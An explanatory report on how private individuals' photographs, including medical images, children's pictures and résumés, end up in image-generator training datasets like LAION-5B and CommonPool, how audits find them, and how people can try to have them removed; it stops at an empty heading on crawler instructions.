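# Private people's photographs in image-generator training data, and how to keep models from reproducing them

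## How a personal photograph reaches an image generator

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Google's Imagen, is a computer program that makes a picture from a written description. Developers train these programs on billions of pictures with accompanying text, much of it collected automatically from the public web. The web holds news photographs and product shots, but also holiday snaps, scanned passports and pictures of patients. The collections therefore include a great many private individuals, meaning people who are not publicly known and have few photographs online. The difference between a private individual and a public figure is one of degree, and a village councillor, for example, falls somewhere in between.

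A trained image generator can sometimes reproduce one of its training photographs, or draw a real person in a scene that never took place. The possible remedies depend on how the photograph got into the training data. Suppose a woman called Nora Feldhaus (an invented name) turns forty, and her sister puts a snapshot of the party on the family blog. When the blog software asks for a description of the picture, the sister types "Nora Feldhaus blowing out her birthday candles".

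### From the blog to a table of addresses

The description goes into the page's code as alt-text, which screen readers read aloud to blind visitors and search engines use to index pictures. Buschek and Thorp report in *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation of one large training set, that under 40% of web images have alt-text. The two datasets described below would not have included the snapshot if the sister had left the description blank. Her description serves as the picture's caption, and it contains a name.

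Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008, carries out the next step. It publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month, and a recent one covers around 3 billion pages. Its software follows robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that the operator doesn't want crawled. If the company hosting the blog hasn't blocked the crawler this way, the page enters the archive. Nora has no control over this, and her sister may not either.

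Dataset builders then collect images and their text from the archive. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers at LAION, a German nonprofit, did this. They searched Common Crawl's files for images with alt-text, downloaded the pictures, and discarded any with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether each picture matched its text.

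CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and turns a piece of text into another list of the same length. OpenAI trained it so that the lists for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match, where 1 means the same direction and values near 0 mean the two have little to do with each other. Embeddings of similar photographs also lie close together, so they can be used to search a collection and find duplicates. A face embedding works the same way but represents only a face.

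LAION scored how well each caption fit its image and kept English pairs scoring at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages scoring at least 0.26. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. A picture of a cake whose caption mentions birthday candles has a fair chance of passing, but a small difference in score can decide it. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the remaining pairs were within 0.01 of the cut-off, so a slightly stricter threshold would have excluded about 937 million of them. The scoring did not distinguish private individuals from public figures.

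A year later, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues released a larger collection called CommonPool in *DATACOMP* (2023), as raw material for a competition in choosing training data. They took 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and caption from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion of the pictures, and succeeded with 16.8 billion. Filters for sexual images and abusive text cut this to 13.6 billion. Removing pictures that matched the competition's test images left 13.1 billion, and CommonPool is a random sample of 12.8 billion of those.

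CommonPool has no CLIP cut-off because contestants were meant to choose their own filters, so it may include snapshots that fell below LAION's threshold. The team ran a face detector, which locates faces in an image without identifying the people. The download script blurs the detected faces unless the user switches the blurring off.

### Addresses instead of pictures

Each team released a table rather than the photographs themselves. Each row holds an image's web address, its caption, its size and a few scores. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a program that visits each address and saves what it finds. For LAION-5B, this takes about a week with ten machines. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that every such download is a fresh crawl of the web.

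If Nora's sister deletes the snapshot at her request, its address in LAION-5B no longer leads anywhere. Schuhmann and colleagues describe this as automatic removal from the dataset. People who download later won't get the picture, which is an advantage over a packaged archive that would still contain it. But the caption stays in the table with Nora's name in it, and earlier users keep their copies of the photograph. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 12.8 million rows of CommonPool in April 2025 and found that 21.4% of the links failed. The rows with failed links still had their captions, addresses and annotations. By then, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, according to the hosting platform's counter.

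Nora can also ask the maintainers to delete her row, and both teams accept such requests. But deletion doesn't change copies of the table that people have already saved or models that developers have already trained, and the snapshot stays on the blog, where the next crawler can find it. If a cousin has pinned the picture on Pinterest, which accounts for about one in every forty pairs in LAION-5B, that copy has its own row, which her request doesn't cover. Gadre and colleagues removed duplicate rows by comparing addresses and captions rather than images, so a picture at two addresses stays in twice.

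Several developers trained image generators on LAION's datasets. Stable Diffusion was trained for its first 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B, with pictures shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and then on subsets that LAION had selected for high resolution or visual appeal. The early training could therefore have included a small, plain party snapshot that the later training left out. Midjourney also trained on part of LAION-5B, and Imagen on part of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller release. These uses went against the advice of LAION's own researchers, who recommended the data for academic work only. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse material in it, and published a version without the links to the detected material in August 2024.

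It is unclear whether any well-known commercial model has trained on CommonPool, because its licence permits commercial use and companies often keep their training data secret. Schuhmann and colleagues say that most companies build their closed collections by crawling the web in the same way. If so, snapshots like Nora's commonly enter training data, but outsiders can see them only in the open datasets.

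### How the model learns from the picture

The generators in question are diffusion models, and their training consists of removing noise from pictures. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the procedure that later systems build on. The training program takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

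$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. At early steps the picture is slightly grainy, and by the last step practically nothing of it remains. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the caption $c$. Its task is to predict the noise. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average squared error of that prediction:

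$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\theta$ denotes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. After each small batch of images, the training program changes these numbers slightly to lower the loss. Ho and colleagues worked without captions. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, added layers that let encoded text steer the prediction. It also applied the whole process to a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduces the computing needed.

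To generate a picture, the program runs the procedure backwards. It starts from pure noise and a user's prompt. The network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts part of it, adds a little new random noise, and repeats these steps until a clean picture is left. The program doesn't use any stored photographs during this process, so anything in the result that resembles Nora's snapshot must come from the network's parameters.

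Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters and 160 million training images, or between five and six parameters per image. The ratio is even lower counting the billions of image-text pairs used early in its training. The network therefore cannot store every image in detail, but it can store some, and the training loss largely determines which ones.

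The best prediction under a squared error is an average over the possibilities. Imagine ten thousand different photographs that all have the caption "birthday party". Under heavy noise, any of them might be the one underneath, so the best guess blends them, and the network picks up what birthday parties have in common. Now imagine that one photograph occurs three hundred times, always with the same caption, and that no other picture shares this caption. Only one image can be underneath. The noise then follows by subtraction:

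$$\epsilon = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

A network that has retained $x_0$ can bring its error on these rows to zero. Because the loss is averaged over all rows, retaining this picture lowers the loss three hundred times as much as retaining a picture that occurs once. Given the caption as a prompt, the network will then produce the photograph from almost any starting noise. Nasr and colleagues therefore focused their search on duplicated images, which earlier research had found to be orders of magnitude more likely to be reproduced. Near-duplicates, which differ slightly in crop, compression or size, have the same effect, as do repeated passes over the same data.

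In principle, the argument applies to every training image. A network with the lowest possible value of this loss on a finite dataset would generate little except its training images. The loss of real networks stays well above that minimum, which is why they can generate new images.

### Three ways a person can appear

Memorization is the usual word for what a model retains about particular training images, as opposed to general patterns. The word needs a qualifier to distinguish retaining one photograph from learning what a person looks like.

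A near-copy is a generated image almost identical to one training image. Stable Diffusion's training data included a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". When Nasr and colleagues entered her name as a prompt, the model returned practically the same portrait. On their scale of pixel differences, where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum, the two were 0.031 apart. The researchers pictured only public figures, including Lotz, because they did not want to expose private individuals a second time.

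A likeness is a new image in which a particular real person is recognizable, though it copies no single photograph. A model can produce some people's likenesses from their names alone, an ability this report calls identity memorization. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion drew a recognizable Obama, yet even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. Nasr and colleagues did not count this as memorization because their definition covers only near-copies, but they acknowledged that such pictures could still harm people's privacy.

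A likeness can also come from photographs the user supplies. Somebody saves five pictures of Nora from the blog, uses them to adapt a base model (an image generator as its developer trained it), and then asks for an image of Nora in handcuffs. Adapting a model this way is called personalization. It works even if the base model was never trained on a picture of Nora, so removing her snapshot from the training data does not prevent it, though removal does prevent the model from learning a near-copy from that snapshot.

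### Presence in the data, and whether it matters by itself

As far as anyone has shown, image generators do not reproduce most of their training photographs in recognizable form. Nasr and colleagues recovered somewhat more than a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen, even though they searched where they were most likely to find them. Hong and colleagues, who are critical of the whole practice, also grant that a model need not leak personal information from its training set. If Nora's snapshot occurs once among billions, the odds of a near-copy are probably very small.

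Collecting the snapshot may still have been unacceptable. LAION held that material on the open web "was intended to be shared freely", but it concedes in its own documentation that nobody notified the people in the pictures and that they may never have agreed to the upload. Hong and colleagues respond with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the norms of the context it came from. Information at a public web address can still flow in a way that violates those norms. The sister posted the snapshot for relatives and friends, and the crawl carried it, with Nora's full name, to companies building a product. If that flow was inappropriate, it was already inappropriate when the snapshot was collected, even if a later test finds no near-copies.

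The theory is less decisive where norms are still forming. A developer could argue that training is no different from what search engines do, since they have copied family blogs for decades without much protest. Hong and colleagues offer a fair reply. Most of the images they could trace in their samples of résumés and unblurred faces were online before 2022, before popular image generators existed, so the people who uploaded them could hardly have had this use in mind. Search engines also send visitors to the blog and eventually drop pictures that the blogger deletes, whereas deleting a picture does not remove what a trained model has retained from it.

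## Auditing a training set for private people

A developer who wants to keep private individuals out of an image generator first has to find out how many are in the training data and what kinds of pictures they appear in. Nobody can look through billions of images, so auditors draw a random sample and run software over the captions and pictures to flag any that might show a private individual. They then check the flagged ones themselves, because the software makes many mistakes. If a document in a picture might be a fake or a specimen, they search for the same person elsewhere online. Finally, they scale the count up to the whole dataset and calculate a margin of error.

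Random sampling measures how common a kind of picture is, but it is a poor way to find a particular one. If an auditor draws one row in a thousand, a particular birthday snapshot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. The best-known discoveries in LAION-5B came from searches for a certain kind of picture. Finding such pictures proves that they are in the dataset but gives little idea of how many there are.

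### What people found in LAION-5B

In September 2022 a Californian artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website for searching LAION-5B. The site returned two pictures of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013, before and after surgery. Lapine has a rare genetic condition, and she had signed a form that allowed only the doctor to use the photographs. The doctor died in 2018, and she suspects that somebody then took them from the practice's files. *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) reports that Ars Technica checked her records and confirmed that the dataset linked to the images. The search also turned up thousands of similar photographs of patients, but the article doesn't explain how they were counted, so the figure is better read as an impression than as an estimate.

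No source shows an image generator reproducing these photographs. Lapine's name was not attached to them, and Ars Technica cautioned that the find did not mean anyone could now generate her face. Some summaries went further. An older version of *Incident 465* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, described Stable Diffusion and Imagen as "able to regurgitate" the medical photographs. The only report filed under the incident is the Ars Technica article, which contains no such finding. The editors have since corrected the entry, which now records only that the photographs were in the dataset.

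A year later, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The researchers started with links that LAION's own filter had marked as unsafe. They ran these through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces a picture to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with those of known abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they did not view the pictures themselves, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them confirmed. LAION then withdrew the dataset.

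Thiel considered the count a significant undercount, partly because fingerprint lists are incomplete and partly because many links no longer worked. LAION (2024) later compared the dataset with some 16 million fingerprints and web addresses from two child protection organizations, as well as Thiel's own list. It found 2,236 matching links and called this an upper bound, since many of them probably no longer work. The bound applies only to images that the organizations already knew about, so it can be consistent with Thiel's view. For the same reason, it can't rule out estimates of many thousands of links, although LAION took it to refute them.

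In 2024 Hye Jung Han, a researcher at the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, reported finding ordinary photographs of children, 170 of Brazilian children in June and 190 of Australian children in July. Ars Technica reported that the Brazilian photographs came mostly from family and parenting blogs, and that some were stills from YouTube videos with few views. One photograph shows a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister. Han used the caption and the file's metadata to find both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born.

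Human Rights Watch's *Australia* describes a picture of two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural in Perth. The caption contained their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool, none of which Han could find anywhere else on the internet. Another picture came from a YouTube video that its owner had set to "unlisted", which kept it out of search results. LAION disputed that the dataset linked to anything outside the public internet, according to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Anybody who has the address of an unlisted video can watch it, but the owner had chosen the setting so that strangers wouldn't come across it.

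LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the links. By September, Human Rights Watch (2024) had raised its count to 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. It had also verified that the pictures it had reported were gone from the new release.

Human Rights Watch warned that models trained on LAION-5B can reproduce identical copies of their training material, including photographs of real people. LAION denied that models could reproduce personal data verbatim. That is wrong as a general claim, because *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had already documented the near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait, and a portrait with a name attached is personal data under European law. But nobody has shown a near-copy of any of the children's pictures. ABC News (2024) found no known reports of a model inadvertently reproducing a real child's photograph, although an Australian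 computer scientist it interviewed thought models could do it.

Human Rights Watch also pointed to at least 85 Brazilian girls whose classmates had used AI tools to make sexual images of them. The classmates used photographs from the girls' social media profiles, so removing images from LAION-5B would not have prevented this. The group argued that training on real children makes a model better at depicting children in general. That is plausible, but if so, it makes little difference which children are in the data.

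### A random sample of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues drew a random sample of 12.8 million rows from CommonPool, a thousandth of the dataset. They downloaded the sample with the default face blurring switched on, though this blurring misses many faces.

A photograph of a passport may have a caption with no personal details, so Hong and colleagues needed software that reads text inside images. They tested four such programs on 100 images whose text they had transcribed by hand. The best, PaddleOCR, recognized only 68% of the words. They then ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding personal information, over the captions and the extracted text. Presidio looks for patterns such as the digits of a card number and for words that seem to be names. It flagged a name in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. Many of the flags were false, so the researchers counted identity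 documents and other sensitive items only after looking at them.

A real name may still belong to a public figure. The team searched for some 48,000 well-known living people, defined as those with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages, and found them in about 113,000 rows. Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else. Presidio also flagged names in over a million captions that mention nobody on the list, but not all of these names belong to private individuals. Some belong to brands, cartoon characters or people who died long ago, and the list would also miss a public figure such as a footballer with biographies in only ten languages. There is no agreed test for identifying the private individuals among these names, and Hong and colleagues do not estimate how many CommonPool contains.

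They did find 142 rows that combined a full name with a person's religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 of these showed a face. One was a picture of a couple, with a caption that named a high school student attending a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an interview. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity covers this sort of case well, since the crawl led to a use of the picture quite different from the one the student had agreed to.

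The team searched for identity documents and found credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. It reported examples rather than a total. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and some pictures showed fake documents that were apparently advertisements for forgeries. One social security number was on a military document that an account in the person's name seems to have posted on social media. CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

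The team tried three ways of finding images of children. First, a keyword search found a child's passport, several birth certificates, and a photograph of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. These images mostly came from news articles and blogs, whose publishers may well have had the parents' consent for that one use. Second, the team looked at websites that a commercial classifier had labelled safe for kids. This produced nearly 13,000 rows, but they were largely toys and cartoons, and a third came from a forum about radio-controlled models.

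The last approach was to check 52 websites certified as complying with the American law on children's online privacy. They accounted for 315 rows, of which 14 showed a child's face and 14 contained a name. Most pictures of children are evidently on other kinds of websites. The pictures Human Rights Watch found came from family blogs, schools and hired photographers, so an auditor would do better to start with those sources.

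Photographs can also contain hidden tags written by the camera or phone, sometimes including the coordinates of where they were taken. CommonPool's download program extracts and stores these tags. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The download had garbled the tags, so Hong and colleagues extracted them again for 5,000 of the images and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. Around 6% of those also had a full name in another tag. Scaled up to all of CommonPool, these rates suggest that roughly 29 million images have precise coordinates, and that between one and two million of those also have a name.

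The name in a photograph's metadata tags is often that of the camera's owner or the photographer, who may not be in the picture. The image generators described earlier train on the picture and its caption without these tags, so the main danger is that somebody searches the dataset itself and finds out where a family lives.

### From 168 résumés to 168,000

The team examined résumés most closely, because they contain so much personal information in one place. They searched the text inside the images for terms such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae", left out samples with filler text, and got 3,770 results. They could still download 3,634 of these. The researchers then looked at each picture and discarded those that were illegible, obviously invented or not résumés, which left 805.

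A realistic résumé can still be a template with a made-up name, so the researchers searched for each person online and accepted a résumé only if at least three facts, such as the middle name, job title, city or year of graduation, matched a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page. They confirmed 168 résumés. Of these, 112 contained a physical address, and some listed a passport number, a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

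Since the sample was a random thousandth of CommonPool, the estimate for the whole is a thousand times the count. A second random sample would have produced a slightly different number. For rare items, the typical variation (the standard error) is about the square root of the count:

$$\hat N=\frac{168}{0.001}=168{,}000,\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{168}}{0.001}\approx 13{,}000$$

An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues give a wider interval, 136,000 to 200,000, because they calculated several intervals in the same study, which raises the chance that at least one misses the true value. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which widens each interval enough to keep that overall chance at 5%. Here, the corrected interval extends about two and a half standard errors either way.

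The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for résumés that the keywords missed or the 637 plausible ones that the team could not match to anyone. If all 637 were genuine, the estimate would be 805,000. The figures also count images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 confirmed résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. The team treats 136,000 as a lower bound, which seems right to me for images but not for people.

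The counts from Human Rights Watch cannot be scaled up to the whole dataset. Han looked at 5,850 links and found 190 photographs of Australian children. At that rate, LAION-5B's 5.85 billion links would include 190 million such photographs, or about seven for each of Australia's roughly 27 million inhabitants, adults included. In Ars Technica's *AI trains on kids’ photos even when parents use strict privacy settings* (2024), Han spoke of a random sample of about 5,000 photos. According to Information Age, LAION called the samples "handpicked", and the arithmetic suggests that LAION is right about this.

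A truly random sample of 5,850 rows would rarely contain anything uncommon. For example, confirmed résumés occur about once in 76,000 rows of CommonPool, so a sample of that size would contain none more than 90% of the time. Han also told ABC News that children seemed to be over-represented in LAION-5B, but the sample cannot establish that. Human Rights Watch is surely right that its finds are an undercount, since almost all of the dataset remains unexamined, but they don't provide a rate.

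### How audits go wrong

False alarms are the easiest errors to deal with, because a person can look at the picture and discard it, so they mainly take up time. Nearly four in five of the downloaded résumé candidates were useless, and Presidio regularly flagged random strings of digits as account numbers. People also disagree about what counts as a hit. Reviewers might differ, for example, on whether a child's face without a name is private. LAION says that Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links and that many of them contained no sensitive information, though it removed the matching rows anyway. It did not explain how it decided which information was sensitive.

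Missed pictures are harder to deal with because nobody sees them. Software that fails to read a third of the words in an image will overlook some passports. Hong and colleagues also annotated only English text, but more than half of the pairs in LAION-5B, which overlaps substantially with CommonPool, are in other languages or in no language that LAION could identify. An auditor searching only in English would probably have missed many of the Brazilian children. When searching for names alongside religion, race or sexual orientation, the team discarded flagged names that were not exactly two words long. This sensible shortcut removes many false matches, but it also excludes people who use two surnames, as is common in much of Latin America.

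The check that a person is real has a similar weakness, because it works best for people with a public LinkedIn profile and worst for those who have stayed off the internet. The two boys in Perth would have failed it, because Han found nothing about them anywhere else. An auditor who counts only confirmed people will therefore undercount private people in particular.

Dead links cause another kind of undercount. More than a fifth of the sampled CommonPool links failed in 2025, although all of them had worked when Gadre and colleagues built the collection two years earlier. A developer who downloaded the data early may have trained on pictures that a later auditor can't see. About 35% of the failures were missing pages. In another 19%, the server refused access, but some of those pictures still opened in an ordinary browser, so the site was probably blocking the download program. Links whose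 captions mentioned credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, so the auditors lost a little more of the material they most wanted to find.

### Datasets that outsiders cannot inspect

All these audits depended on LAION and the DataComp team publishing their tables. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could examine LAION-5B only because the dataset was open, and that companies' private collections go unexamined. LAION makes the same point in its defence. The result is somewhat unfair, since the organizations that let outsiders examine their data have taken most of the criticism.

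Outsiders who suspect that a closed dataset contains a particular person's pictures have to argue from indirect evidence, as in a lawsuit against xAI, whose chatbot Grok generates images. In August 2026, CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reported that victims of child sexual abuse had filed a class action in California, alleging that xAI trained Grok on real images and videos of abuse. No court has ruled on the allegation, and xAI did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

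The plaintiffs base their argument about training on Grok's terms of service, which they say treat anything posted on X as training material. If so, abuse images posted there probably went into the training data too. The suspicion is reasonable, but the terms only establish what xAI allows itself to use, and it may have filtered out some of that material. The plaintiffs also allege that Grok has generated images of the lead plaintiff. Even if it has, that would not prove that images of her were in the training data, because a user could have supplied a photograph of her.

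The abuse victim's lawsuit against xAI was at least the second class action of its kind, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). In the other, the plaintiffs have added Stability AI as a defendant. CyberScoop reported that they allege the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that the model had trained on abuse images. In that case, outsiders can at least inspect LAION-5B. But Stability AI told 404 Media in 2023 that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of it, and an audit of the full dataset can't show which rows the filter removed.

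A direct check of Grok's training data would be technically simple. According to the complaint, the lead plaintiff's images have well-known fingerprints, and xAI could compare them with the data much as LAION did with its links. Nobody outside the company can run this check without access to the data.

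## Finding and removing your own photographs from a training set

People who suspect that a dataset includes their photographs can search it, register an opt-out (a request or machine-readable signal asking developers not to train on an image), or write to the dataset's maintainers or the website that hosts the picture. If they run the website themselves, they can also leave instructions for crawlers. All of these steps except searching depend on someone else's cooperation.

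| Step | Who has to act | What goes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering an opt-out | Developers who check the registry | The picture, from their later downloads | The dataset row, the web page, copies at other addresses |
| Writing to the maintainers | The maintainers | The row, from the tables they control | Tables and pictures that others have saved, the web page |
| Writing to the website | The site's operator | The picture at that address | The row and its caption, copies elsewhere, earlier downloads |
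| Signalling to crawlers | The site's operator, then whoever runs the crawler or download tool | The picture, from later collection | Everything already collected |

None of these steps changes an already trained model. Lapine, the artist who found medical photographs of herself in LAION-5B, would have trouble using any of them. She probably doesn't hold the copyright, since her doctor took the photographs. She also doesn't control the website they were on, and LAION had published their addresses before she knew about any of this.

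### Searching by text, image or face

Spawning, a start-up founded by artists, runs Have I Been Trained, the website Lapine used. According to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*, visitors could type in keywords or upload a picture. The site searched LAION-5B by comparing CLIP embeddings, so a text search looked for pictures that fit the words, whether or not the captions contained them. CLIP has presumably never learned what Nora Feldhaus looks like, so a search for her name could have returned strangers at birthday parties and missed her own snapshot. Someone with the table itself could find the snapshot by searching the captions for her name.

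Searching with an uploaded picture is more promising, but the embedding represents the whole image, including the setting and the framing. Lapine's search with a recent photograph found two pictures taken nine years earlier, but it might have missed a group photograph with her in the back row. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that someone is absent from the dataset.

LAION's volunteers recommended their own search tool to people who wanted to find and remove their pictures. Hong and colleagues report that the tool's website no longer works, though anyone with the necessary skills can still run the code.

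A face search compares only the faces, so it can match a person across very different pictures. PimEyes, a commercial service, searches the public web this way. It can help people find the websites that host a picture, but it doesn't show whether the picture is in a training set. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025) reports that the company had handled nearly 582,000 takedown requests so far that year, 58% of them successfully. The article also gives an average of 390 photo deletion requests a day, or about 142,000 a year, so the two figures probably count different things.

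People can also use such a search on someone else's face. Werdmuller (2022), in *Have I Been Trained?*, describes uploading a self-portrait and getting back pictures of friends as well. A stalker with a photograph of Nora could run the same search, and a match might include her name in the caption. Hong and colleagues raise this concern about LAION's tool. A service could make searchers prove that the face is theirs, but requiring an identity document would conflict with Lapine's wish to have her pictures removed "without sacrificing personal information".

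Have I Been Trained may now have its own face search. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of data-licensing initiatives, lists a feature called Face Reveal as launched on 14 September 2025. The profile doesn't describe the feature, and only its name suggests that it searches for faces. A month later, Spawning's blog had no announcement of it, and the latest post was from December 2024. This is too little evidence to count on the feature.

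They may not be able to use the site at all. The same profile described it as under maintenance in April 2026. In May, commenters on The Human-Made Art Society's *The EU Just Gave Artists Real Teeth. Time to Use Them* found it still down, and one thought it had been down for some time. It is unclear whether the site has since reopened, or whether developers can still consult the opt-outs registered there.

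### Registering an opt-out

While the site worked, a visitor who found a match could add it to Spawning's Do Not Train Registry. The registry lists web addresses because, according to Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, there is no effective way to register a request never to use any image that looks like a given one. If Nora's snapshot is on the blog and on Pinterest, each copy needs its own entry. A download program can compare each address in a dataset's table with such a list before it fetches the picture.

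Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes two other ways to register. After sending an email from an official address, website owners could register a whole domain, including any pictures they added later. A browser extension let people register pictures on other people's sites, including pictures outside LAION-5B, if they already knew where the pictures were.

Registration doesn't delete any images. Developers have to obtain the list, which Spawning supplied through its own software, and skip the addresses on it. In December 2022 Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, announced that it would do this for Stable Diffusion 3. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* gives 3 March 2023 as the deadline for registering. VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* reports that Emad Mostaque,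 then the company's chief executive, admitted the job was "actually quite difficult due to size" and asked what would happen to an image on a news site. Outsiders can't check whether the company kept its promise without a list of the images it trained on.

The registry had about 80 million entries by then. According to Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023), people had registered only about 40,000 of them, or one in 2,000, by picking out pictures on the search site. The rest came through platforms and large rights holders such as ArtStation and Shutterstock. Private people have no picture agency to register their snapshots in bulk, although a company that hosts family blogs could register its domains.

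Spawning intended the registry for rights holders. Lapine could perhaps have registered her two image addresses anyway, and a developer who consulted the list would then have skipped them. But Spawning says commercial developers must respect opt-outs because of the European copyright directive, which protects opt-outs by rights holders. A developer who ignored a request from the person pictured would probably not have broken that rule.

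### Writing to the dataset's maintainers

A friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to get her pictures out of the dataset. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer, advised asking the website to take them down, since LAION hosted no images. He also suggested that people could circulate a list of unwanted image addresses, which developers could choose to exclude. LAION had a removal form under the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but Ars Technica found that it applied only to photographs with a name attached, and Lapine's had none. Ars Technica noted that this limit does little to protect people, since a face search can often supply the name.

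LAION now applies a broader rule. In *Questions, answered*, it accepts requests from people who appear in the picture and no longer mentions a name as a condition. The answer addresses EU citizens, but the GDPR covers any organization that processes personal data through an establishment in the EU. LAION is a German association, so Lapine, a Californian, should be able to invoke the GDPR.

People who find only their name in a caption can't get the row removed, because LAION holds that a name is not personal data unless it comes with a picture of the person or other identifying data. This is hard to reconcile with LAION's *PRIVACY POLICY*, which gives a name as its first example of something that identifies a person. If Nora's sister had photographed only the cake, the caption would still record whose birthday it was.

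When LAION can verify a request, it removes the row from the data it stores and from future releases, but it says it can't do anything about past releases that circulate on file-sharing networks. Older versions can also survive on an official host. If the repository keeps earlier versions, deleting a row from the current table leaves it in the old ones unless the maintainers also erase the history. In *Legal issue(s)*, alexjc (2023), a complainant in Austria, objected that LAION kept its tables in such a repository and alleged that it had processed no removals there in over a year. That allegation is one person's account. Another user replied that the law exempts research, and someone with moderator rights eventually closed and locked the discussion without giving the formal answer alexjc had requested.

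Requests based on copyright fare worse because LAION refuses them, citing European and German exceptions for research. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found many of his pictures through Have I Been Trained and asked LAION to remove them. PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023) reported that he received a lawyers' letter and a bill for $1,000. Private people who write to LAION should therefore base the request on their privacy, even if they also took the photograph.

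An organization can get more photographs removed than one person can. LAION deleted the rows matching Human Rights Watch's 399 links before it released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B. The children and their parents didn't have to search for anything or fill in a form. But Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* notes that the group had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, so many more identifiable children are probably still in it.

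A published list of sensitive rows would lead people straight to the pictures, so LAION published the cleaned table instead. Owners of the old table can compare the two and delete the rows missing from the new one. LAION considers this comparison safe because it also removed about 65 million rows that its filters marked as probably unsafe, or 176 million in a stricter version, and the few sensitive rows are hidden among them. LAION urged everyone still using LAION-5B to switch, but it can't force them to. People have to state their affiliation to get the new version, which would at least allow LAION to tell them about later removals. It could not easily do this for people who downloaded the old version anonymously.

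### Writing to the website

Beaumont's advice to ask the website to delete the picture did not help Lapine, but it was not wrong, since deletion affects later downloads of every dataset that links to that copy.

Finding every operator that hosts a copy of your photograph is difficult. LAION-5B lists the address of each image file but not of the page where it appeared, and the file may be on a server unconnected to the person who posted it. Of the 168 confirmed résumés in Hong and colleagues' sample of CommonPool, 54 came from an address belonging to Microsoft's search engine Bing and 53 from Pinterest's image server. Deleting a résumé from a personal website won't necessarily remove those copies.

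Lapine has better evidence than most people because she can show website operators the form that allowed only her doctor to use the photographs. She would still have to find every copy and persuade each operator to remove it.

### Leaving instructions for crawlers

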